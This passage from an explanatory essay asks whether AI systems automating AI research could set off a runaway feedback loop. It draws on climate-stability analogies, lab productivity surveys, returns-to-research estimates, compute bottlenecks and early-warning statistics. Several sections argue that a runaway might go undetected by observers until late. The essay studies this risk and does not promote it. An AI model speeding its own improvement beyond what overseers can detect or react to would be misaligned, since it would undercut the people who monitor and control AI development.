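But the thermostat can fail. *Instability in the geological regulation of Earth's climate* (Hülse and Ridgwell, 2025) describes simulations in which a massive release of CO₂ eventually causes an ice age. The warming increases the supply of phosphorus, a nutrient, and the seas then bury so much organic carbon that the climate cools past its starting point. *Carbon cycle instability for high-CO2 exoplanets* (Graham and Pierrehumbert, 2024) describes planets that receive less sunlight and have much more CO₂ than Earth. On some of these planets, rain decreases as CO₂ rises, so the rocks remove less CO₂ and the process that stabilises Earth's climate causes further warming instead.

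Another possibility is that Earth stayed habitable by luck. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, tested this with 100,000 simulated planets. Each planet had a random set of feedbacks that warmed or cooled it at a rate that depended on its current temperature. A planet failed if its temperature left the range from −10 °C to 60 °C within three billion years.

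Tyrrell also subjected the planets to random shocks, representing events such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. A typical planet would experience about 12,000 small shocks of around 2 °C, 220 medium ones of around 8 °C and two or three large ones of around 32 °C. Tyrrell simulated each planet 100 times, with different shocks and starting temperatures but the same feedbacks.

Both luck and feedbacks affected whether the simulated planets stayed habitable. About 9% of the 100,000 planets stayed habitable in at least one of their 100 runs, but only one did so in all 100. Luck alone would have spread the successes evenly over the planets, and feedbacks alone would have made each planet either always succeed or always fail. In separate tests, a planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs, and one with ideal stabilising feedbacks survived all 1,000.

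The result most relevant to the argument from past stability is that planets that had survived one run had a 39% chance of surviving a second, compared with a success rate of about 1.5% across all runs. A single success was therefore strong evidence that a planet had good feedbacks, which fits Thomas's argument that survivors can learn from their own survival. But it was far from proof that the planet was safe, since 61% of the repeat runs failed.

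Laplace's rule would have given a 67% chance of a second success. That estimate was too high because the rule assumes reliable planets are as common as unreliable ones, and most of Tyrrell's planets were unreliable. A similar estimate for AI depends on how common runaway loops are among new kinds of loops, which nobody knows.

The 39% comes from Tyrrell's standard model, which doesn't favour stabilising feedbacks, although every real planet loses more heat as it warms, so it is not an estimate for the Earth. Tyrrell tried adding this effect and made 36 other changes to the assumptions. Success rates varied widely, but luck and feedbacks both mattered every time. Noah Planavsky of Yale told the Earth and space science magazine Eos that researchers had not really tried to think about the role of chance before. Another scientist, Waltham, was more reserved.

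Even if the 39% did apply to the Earth, and it was lucky to last this long, the risk over the next century would be very small. At a constant rate, a 61% risk of failure over three billion years comes to about three in 100 million per century.

### What applies to AI research

Clarke and colleagues use past stability to put an upper limit on the strength of a feedback loop. This is the most useful method to borrow from climate science, and it can be applied to AI. Suppose AI progress did not accelerate by itself during some period, and that a 1% improvement in AI raised research effort by only 0.2%. The strength of the loop was then the returns to research times 0.2. If this was below 1, the returns were below 5. Once AI does all the research, the strength of the loop equals the returns, so it could be well above 1 and progress could run away. If a 1% improvement had instead raised research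 effort by 0.9%, the same stability would mean that the returns were below about 1.1.

A period without acceleration is therefore stronger evidence against runaway AI progress the more of the research AI was already doing. For most of the field's history, AI did very little of it, so the record resembles the climate simulations in which modellers set the path of CO₂ in advance. It can show how quickly improvements get harder to find, but not what happens when improvements in AI feed back into AI research.

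Snowball Earth is also a useful comparison, because the gain rose as the ice spread. The gain in AI research could rise in the same way as AI takes over more of the work, even if no single problem changes in difficulty. But we can't infer from this comparison whether AI's gain will reach 1. Climate scientists can calculate how much sunlight a given area of ice reflects, whereas the effect of automating another research task is much harder to predict.

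The biggest difference is that AI has no counterpart to the physics of heat loss. A warmer planet radiates more heat whatever caused the warming, and scientists can calculate how much more. The closest thing in AI research is that discoveries get harder to find, but the strength of this effect varies widely between fields, and no known law determines it for AI. CLICCS's confidence in ruling out runaway warming from permafrost therefore doesn't automatically extend to runaway AI progress.

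People also respond to limits in ways that a climate can't. They often find ways around a shortage, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but they can also see a danger coming and stop.

Whether anything stops a runaway in time depends partly on speed. The rock thermostat works over hundreds of thousands of years, so it helped keep the Earth habitable as the Sun slowly brightened but can't prevent warming this century. A shortage of chips would slow an AI laboratory almost immediately. New laws, or new factories to relieve the shortage, can take years. If each generation of AI took a few months to build the next, many generations could pass before a new law took effect.

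## How strong the loop in AI research is now

For most of AI's history, a better AI system did very little to speed up the research behind the next one, because people had the ideas, wrote the code and ran the experiments. This changed within about two years. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote only a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Better AI now feeds back into AI research, and economists have begun to estimate how strongly.

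### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct estimate in September 2026. They calculate the gain by multiplying three numbers:

- The returns to research, which they put at 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that laboratories use to improve it.
- The effect of efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a tripling adds about 7.
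- The effect of capability on research productivity, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

With returns of 1, the loop reaches the threshold when a 1% improvement in efficiency makes research 1% more productive. That improvement adds 0.065 points to the index, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

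To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues look at the total change since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code by itself). Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If every point brought the same percentage gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

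With a speed-up of 9% per point, the gain is a little under 0.6. If a laboratory hired enough people to raise its research effort by 1%, the loop would eventually increase that to about 2.3%, where it would level off. Staying at the threshold for all 16 points would have required about a tenfold speed-up.

But the 15% depends heavily on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and each gives a different threshold. The figures below assume that research effort still triples every year.

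| Improvement in efficiency per year | Returns to research | Productivity gain per point needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the largest training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers all of model development, while some of the lower ones cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% a point is already above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean lower returns and a higher threshold.

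The fourfold speed-up is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It comes from engineers' own impressions and describes only people's work, which is one input to research. By one estimate they cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort and chips for the rest, four times as much labour raises total effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. This works out at 3% a point and a gain of about 0.2.

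Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless expect the figure to be rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points can hide this rise. Suppose the speed-up was 1.2-fold after eight points and fourfold after 16. The average increase would still be 9% a point, but over the last eight points it would be about 16% a point, roughly the threshold.

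### Developers who thought they were faster

We have good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, the research nonprofit METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on code they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had saved them time. On average, they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points, according to METR (2026).

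That trial is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. It also makes little difference to the 9% estimate. If AI made engineers 19% slower when Claude Code came out, the later improvement was nearly fivefold instead of fourfold, which raises the estimate to 10% a point.

METR tried to repeat the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI and new ones in about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% withheld some tasks from the study for this reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it unclear how long each task had taken. METR (2026) concluded that the result was probably a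 bad proxy for AI's real effect. The missing tasks were presumably the ones where AI helped most, so the trial may well have understated the benefit.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The survey distinguished speed from value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved a week, but the work is not much more valuable if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

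The same people estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR has doubts about the size of these numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value. METR could look at public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

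If we use a twofold increase instead of Anthropic's fourfold one, the calculation gives 4% per point and a gain of about 0.3. But most people in the survey don't work at a leading AI laboratory, and those who do may benefit more from AI.

### Finished tasks and actual progress

The laboratories also publish measurements that don't rely on opinions. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

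Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% would make research about 1.4 times as fast as it was in March if all the work consisted of tasks lasting two to four hours, a success took no human time and a failure wasted none. At March's rate of 23%, people would still have to do 77% of the work, so they would get through it 1.3 times as fast as they would without AI. At 46%, they would get through it 1.85 times as fast.

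Real research could gain less than this because people have to check an agent's work, or more because an agent that needs a little help may still save hours. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An AI system decided which tasks counted as successes, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

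Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days. As agents take over the easy work, the remaining tasks will determine how fast research can go.

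Measures of AI use have grown even faster than success rates. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher's agents and chatbots produced more than 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. If an agent's workday were as productive as a person's, OpenAI would have had about four times its normal research labour. But high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest.

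Anthropic's figures show a similar spread. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the average engineer there merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Engineers estimated only a fourfold gain in productivity, and METR's survey suggests that the gain in value is smaller still.

Favaro and Clark also tested AI on research decisions, which are more relevant here than lines of code. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than human researchers in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

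These numbers show that the link from better AI to more research work is getting stronger, but not how much faster AI improves as a result. To measure that, outsiders would need to know how much computing power recent models took to train, and reliable figures have been scarce since 2024. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than ever before, but they also had many more chips. OpenAI's models have improved much faster at predicting text since early 2026, though this too could have causes other than AI's help with research.

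### Returns to AI software research

The other uncertain part of the calculation is how quickly improvements in AI software get harder to find. In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson write that once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last, meaning returns are above 1.

Researchers have estimated these returns for several kinds of software by comparing past efficiency gains with the growth of research effort. The first two rows below come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and the others come from Epoch AI studies that Eth and Davidson used.

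| Software | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Computer vision (earlier study) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning Atari and other tasks from less data | 1.6 | – |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | – |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, so progress would speed up if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Chan and colleagues calculate that with returns between 1.2 and 1.9, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

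The ranges are wide, though, and several include values below 1. The studies also tend to count researchers but not the chips they use. Ho and Whitfill found that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, while the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If chips count for half of research effort and OpenAI's chips grew as fast as the world's, the estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to roughly 1.6, which is still above 1 but by about a third less.

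If returns are below 1, a skeptic would be right that the loop doesn't run away, but could still badly underestimate how fast AI improves. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI has just taken over all the research, software efficiency doubles in the first month and the returns are 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, but AI software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

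### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

All of this assumes that AI researchers can continue their work without more chips. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and one estimate suggests that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went into experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much research labour but no more chips, and that labour and chips mattered equally before the change. If researchers can partly make up for the lack of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, research might go ten times as fast (the square root of 100). If they are less able to do so, it might go only about twice as fast, however many researchers the laboratory adds.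 If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra researchers don't help at all.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out which of these is closest to the truth by looking at how laboratories changed their mix of people and chips when the relative price of the two changed. Their results were inconclusive and depend on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Chan and colleagues read the data as suggesting that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If small experiments remain informative, extra AI researchers could make up for many missing chips.

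Some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

Ho and Whitfill published an essay on this subject in 2025, titled *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues describe a useful experiment, in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. This would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour, and cheaper still to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

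Chips for training, as well as for experiments, can limit progress in software. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many of the best-known improvements in algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. They estimate that pretraining became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. Laboratories therefore achieved some of the apparent progress in software only because they kept buying more chips.

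Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T, so doubling A always doubles capability. In the extreme case, capability is T times whichever is smaller, A or T, so raising A helps only until it reaches T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, just as in the usual model. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds no capability until the laboratory gets more chips.

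Reality is probably somewhere between these two models, but the extreme case shows how a record of fast progress could mislead people who expect an explosion. While T was growing every year, the two models could look almost the same. They would differ noticeably only if AI research sped up so much that algorithms got far ahead of the supply of chips.

Laboratories will keep buying chips, so a software loop that needs more of them would slow down rather than stop. Training time would also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues put a large training run at three months or more, so each new generation of models would take at least that long unless laboratories can improve existing models instead of training new ones from scratch.

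### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Most of these calculations treat research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this is odd, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

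Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. Progress speeds up in the long run only if both improve fast enough, because extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and its labour becomes free and unlimited. People can then concentrate on the other half, but those tasks still limit the pace. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can replace another, research can go at most about six times as fast. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Greater efficiency can therefore speed up research only to a limit, which rises only if AI becomes able to do more of the tasks.

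Greater capability alone is not enough either, for a different reason. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient to run, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work. If those chips can supply nine times as much labour as the human staff, research can go at most ten times as fast as with people alone, even if AI can do every task.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for each kind of progress. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient to run, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the corresponding continuous growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold.

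Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from how long METR's test tasks take people that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people had to do 50% of the work at first, they would have to do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more chips, but still estimates the returns for capability at 3.45.

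Both central estimates are above 1, which implies an intelligence explosion. But all the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges. The more solid finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its returns were lower than capability's in 80% of cases.

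The efficiency estimate is fragile because it counts only staff as research effort. If effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they include chips, the returns for efficiency would fall to about 0.84. The model also leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training. The estimate for capability has a larger margin, but it assumes that METR's test tasks resemble real research and that AI will master the hardest tasks at the same steady rate as the easier ones.

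Tadepalli's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the gain is below 1 today. They estimate how much the latest models add to research now, while Tadepalli asks where current trends would lead if they continued until AI could do nearly all research. A loop with a gain of 0.6 today could end up above or below 1.

### What the years before coding agents can show

The climate scientists' method of using stability to limit the strength of a loop gives a rough idea of how much evidence the older record provides. Suppose that before 2025, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research 1% more productive, which is probably too high given the results of METR's first trial. The gain would then have stayed below 1 as long as the returns to research were below about 15. Every estimate for AI software is far below that, so the stable years before coding agents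 don't rule out any of them.

People who expected a runaway and people who did not should therefore both have predicted a stable record up to 2024. By Bayes' rule, that record is almost no evidence for either view.

The period since February 2025 is more informative. If each point has been worth 9% and the loop has stayed below the threshold throughout, the returns must be below about 1.8. This would rule out Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.9 for language models and most of their range, leaving only values from 1.1 to 1.8. If each point has been worth only 3%, as it might be once we allow for the role of chips, the returns could be as high as 5.

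Even this limit assumes that the loop stayed below the threshold, which nobody has been able to observe directly. Staff and chip numbers both grew quickly in the same period, so AI progress could have sped up without the loop. The period is also very short. If each generation of AI takes several months to train and put to work, the loop has completed only a few cycles since coding agents arrived.

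Most of the data on returns to research also predate coding agents, when people did the work and research effort grew two- or threefold a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, the automated workforce could grow 100-fold within months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

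## Whether a runaway loop would show early signs

Treating past stability as evidence against a runaway assumes that one would have been visible by now. This assumption matters most for the period since early 2025, when coding agents began to do a real share of AI research. A feedback loop above the runaway threshold might have caused an unmistakable acceleration since then, or it might still look like ordinary progress.

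### Past the threshold and still calm

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research much as epidemiologists model a disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and epidemiologists call that average the reproduction number. Burtsev's version for AI research is

R = χa/σ.

- a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
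- χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of this potential that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- σ is how much harder the same improvement makes the next one.

Small improvements grow from one cycle to the next when the loop's gain, R, is above 1. Suppose AI becomes 1% better, which could make research 2% more productive. Reviewers can keep up with only half of the extra work, so research becomes 1% more productive. If the next improvement is also 0.8% harder to find, R is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

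How soon anyone would notice is a separate matter. Imagine that a lucky discovery puts a laboratory 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Near the threshold, that lead grows at a rate of about

λ ≈ vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ),

where v is the speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement comes back as better research. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in Jones's equation.) Take vσ = 0.5 a year, R = 1.1 and τ = half a year. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the bottom is 1 + 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.5 = 1.275, so λ is about 0.039 a year. At that rate the lead takes about 18 years to double, from 1% to 2%.

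The table gives the results for other values of R. For values far from 1, the results come from the model's full equation, because the short formula works only near the threshold.

| R | What happens to a small lead |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves about every 3 years |
| 0.9 | halves about every 17 years |
| 1.1 | doubles about every 18 years |
| 1.5 | doubles about every 4 years |
| 2 | doubles about every 2 years |

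Over three years, a 1% lead would shrink to about 0.9% if R were 0.9 and grow to about 1.1% if R were 1.1. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. These figures depend on setting vσ to 0.5, but not enough to change that conclusion. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and each 1% improvement makes the next 1% harder to find, vσ is about 1.1, and a lead would still take ten years to double with R at 1.1.

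A loop whose R stayed at 1.1 would also give people plenty of time to react. But R might keep rising as AI takes over more of the research, and the table shows how quickly the doubling time would then fall.

An inspector who visited laboratories one at a time could miss a runaway. Suppose a 1% improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7% improvement there and a 0.4% improvement at the other, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Either loop would die out alone, because each improvement would be smaller than the last. But if both laboratories improve by 1%, each then improves by a further 1.1%, and the improvements keep growing.

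### Fast progress without a runaway

A laboratory that doubles its staff and chips may progress twice as fast, but this doesn't change R. In Burtsev's model, faster research brings the benefits of each improvement sooner and uses up the easy discoveries sooner, in the same proportion. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether a loop is stable, since a stable loop can progress faster than a runaway loop does at first.

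Burtsev makes the same point with simulations that use invented numbers. Without any feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and a much more capable AI after 96. With weak feedback that never reaches the threshold, the much more capable AI arrives 22 years sooner. In another simulation, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below the threshold of 1 well before AI reaches human level. The much more capable AI still arrives after 25 years instead of 96.

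AI progress sped up in 2024, but almost certainly not because of recursive self-improvement, since coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures of capability started rising faster around when laboratories introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

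The pace of OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later, in late 2025. Many people credited coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. If coding agents had added a second boost to the first, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original pace, but each company sped up only once. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have been late to train reasoning models on a large scale. Two speed-ups of similar size can have different causes, but this explanation is at least as simple as a feedback loop.

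Burtsev argues that to find out whether a loop is running away, researchers have to measure the feedback and the rising difficulty over several cycles instead of watching the slope of a benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt at this when they compared 9% per index point with a threshold of 15%. Burtsev had no such measurements to put into the model, so its dates are not forecasts.

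### Why infinity needs ever shorter cycles

The delay before an improvement feeds back also limits how explosive growth can become. In Burtsev's model, a lead can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however fast the research goes. With R at 1.1 and half-year cycles, a lead takes at least 3.6 years to double.

Toby Ord, a co-author of the paper on flawed safety arguments, goes further in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). In the equations that economists usually apply to AI, improvement is continuous, and any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Real AI systems improve in steps, and a loop with a minimum generation time can never reach infinity. Growth can do so only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite time.

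Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with more than 600 digits. But it never becomes infinite, because the cycles don't shorten quickly enough. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to capability. The improvements keep getting smaller, yet capability reaches infinity after about 101 years.

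An index of AI capability could grow by a larger percentage every month without ever reaching infinity, though many people would expect otherwise from the early data. Ord points out that if the index grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and this pattern continued, capability after t months would be roughly e^(0.05t²), which is enormous but always finite.

He thinks generation time probably has a lower limit. Some loops in AI development, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions, take seconds but improve only a small part of the system. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. As AI took over the work, cycles would shorten and growth would speed up until the cycles reached their lower limit. Growth would then continue at a fast but constant rate and eventually level off.

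This is reassuring only about literally infinite progress, since research could still run many times as fast as it does with human researchers. Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens next. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the cycles are getting shorter.

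### Slower recovery as a warning

As a loop's gain approaches the threshold of 1, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Scientists who study ecosystems and the climate call this critical slowing down, and they look for it as an early sign that the threshold is near. At a gain of 0.5, a disturbance halves in one trip round the loop. At 0.9 this takes between six and seven trips, and at 0.99 it takes about 69.

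The lingering effects of random shocks also accumulate. If a shock of typical size arrives on every trip around the loop, the variance of the readings is 1/(1 − g²) times the variance of the shocks. That is 1.3 times at a gain of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. The correlation between one reading and the next equals g, so an observer can estimate the gain while the system is still stable.

Ecologists have detected early warning signs in a real lake. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to it over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the lake with added fish more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Detection was easier because the team pushed the lake towards its threshold slowly and could take readings often.

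The method can miss a threshold if the gain jumps past it or if one large shock pushes a stable system into a new state. Researchers still dispute whether early signs preceded Greenland's abrupt warmings in the last ice age. The method can also give false alarms, because larger shocks also make readings more variable.

AI research is a hard case in nearly every respect. It has no resting level to return to, so an observer would have to look for departures from an uncertain trend. The release of a much better model could raise the gain from 0.6 to 1.1 within weeks, leaving little time for early signs to appear. The biggest problem is too little data. With ten trips round the loop and a true gain of 0.9, the estimated correlation would typically be off by about 0.14, too much to tell which side of the threshold the loop is on. With 1,000 trips the error would be about 0.014, but coding agents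 have been around for only a few trips. With the values behind the table above, a lead takes about 17 years to halve when R is 0.9, so the slowing would be hard to see in less than a decade or two.

### Nordhaus looks at the whole economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs in economic statistics, in work he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He asked whether falling computing costs were leading the economy towards a singularity, by which he meant a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth.

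The answer depends on how easily computers can replace other things. Suppose the price of computing halves. If firms respond by buying three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and computing, the fastest-improving part of the economy, becomes a larger share of it. If this continues, computing eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows. If firms buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and the slow-improving parts matter more and more, which is the case Jones's weak links describe.

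An economy on the first path should show several signs before growth takes off. Nordhaus tested for signs including accelerating productivity growth, faster wage growth, a rising share of national income going to the owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in that capital. Most of the tests were negative, and productivity growth had slowed. Both shares were rising, but at a pace that put any singularity about a century away.

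The tests gave good evidence that no broad acceleration of the economy was close when Nordhaus made them. They were not designed to detect a loop inside a few AI laboratories, and his data end before coding agents existed. Even if he repeated them today, a loop that had just crossed its threshold would have to speed up AI research, then improve the products, then change how millions of firms work before it affected national productivity. Finding no acceleration would therefore be very weak evidence against a runaway in its first year or two. Finding acceleration would be far more informative, but it would probably come late.

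### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

A measurement from inside an AI laboratory should show a change much sooner, and OpenAI released one on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from how well they have learned to predict data. The post includes a record of how well OpenAI's models have predicted data since GPT-3.5.

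The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, averaged over the whole text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next word or piece of a word.

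Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models, which OpenAI had all tested on the same unseen sample of its own code. The analysis fitted two straight lines to the models' losses over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation left out an even better internal model.

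The sevenfold figure reflects the slow earlier years as much as the fast recent one. At these rates, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years or so before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The recent pace is a little over three times the average for the whole period. The threefold figure is the fairer comparison if the slow years were unusual, and there are signs that they were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

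In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a feedback loop. OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models. After solving those problems around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the first of the new models as two years of research coming to fruition. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would also have been long enough for another large training run. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

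Other explanations could account for part of the fall:

- OpenAI may have used far more computing power. Its chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computation used in training.
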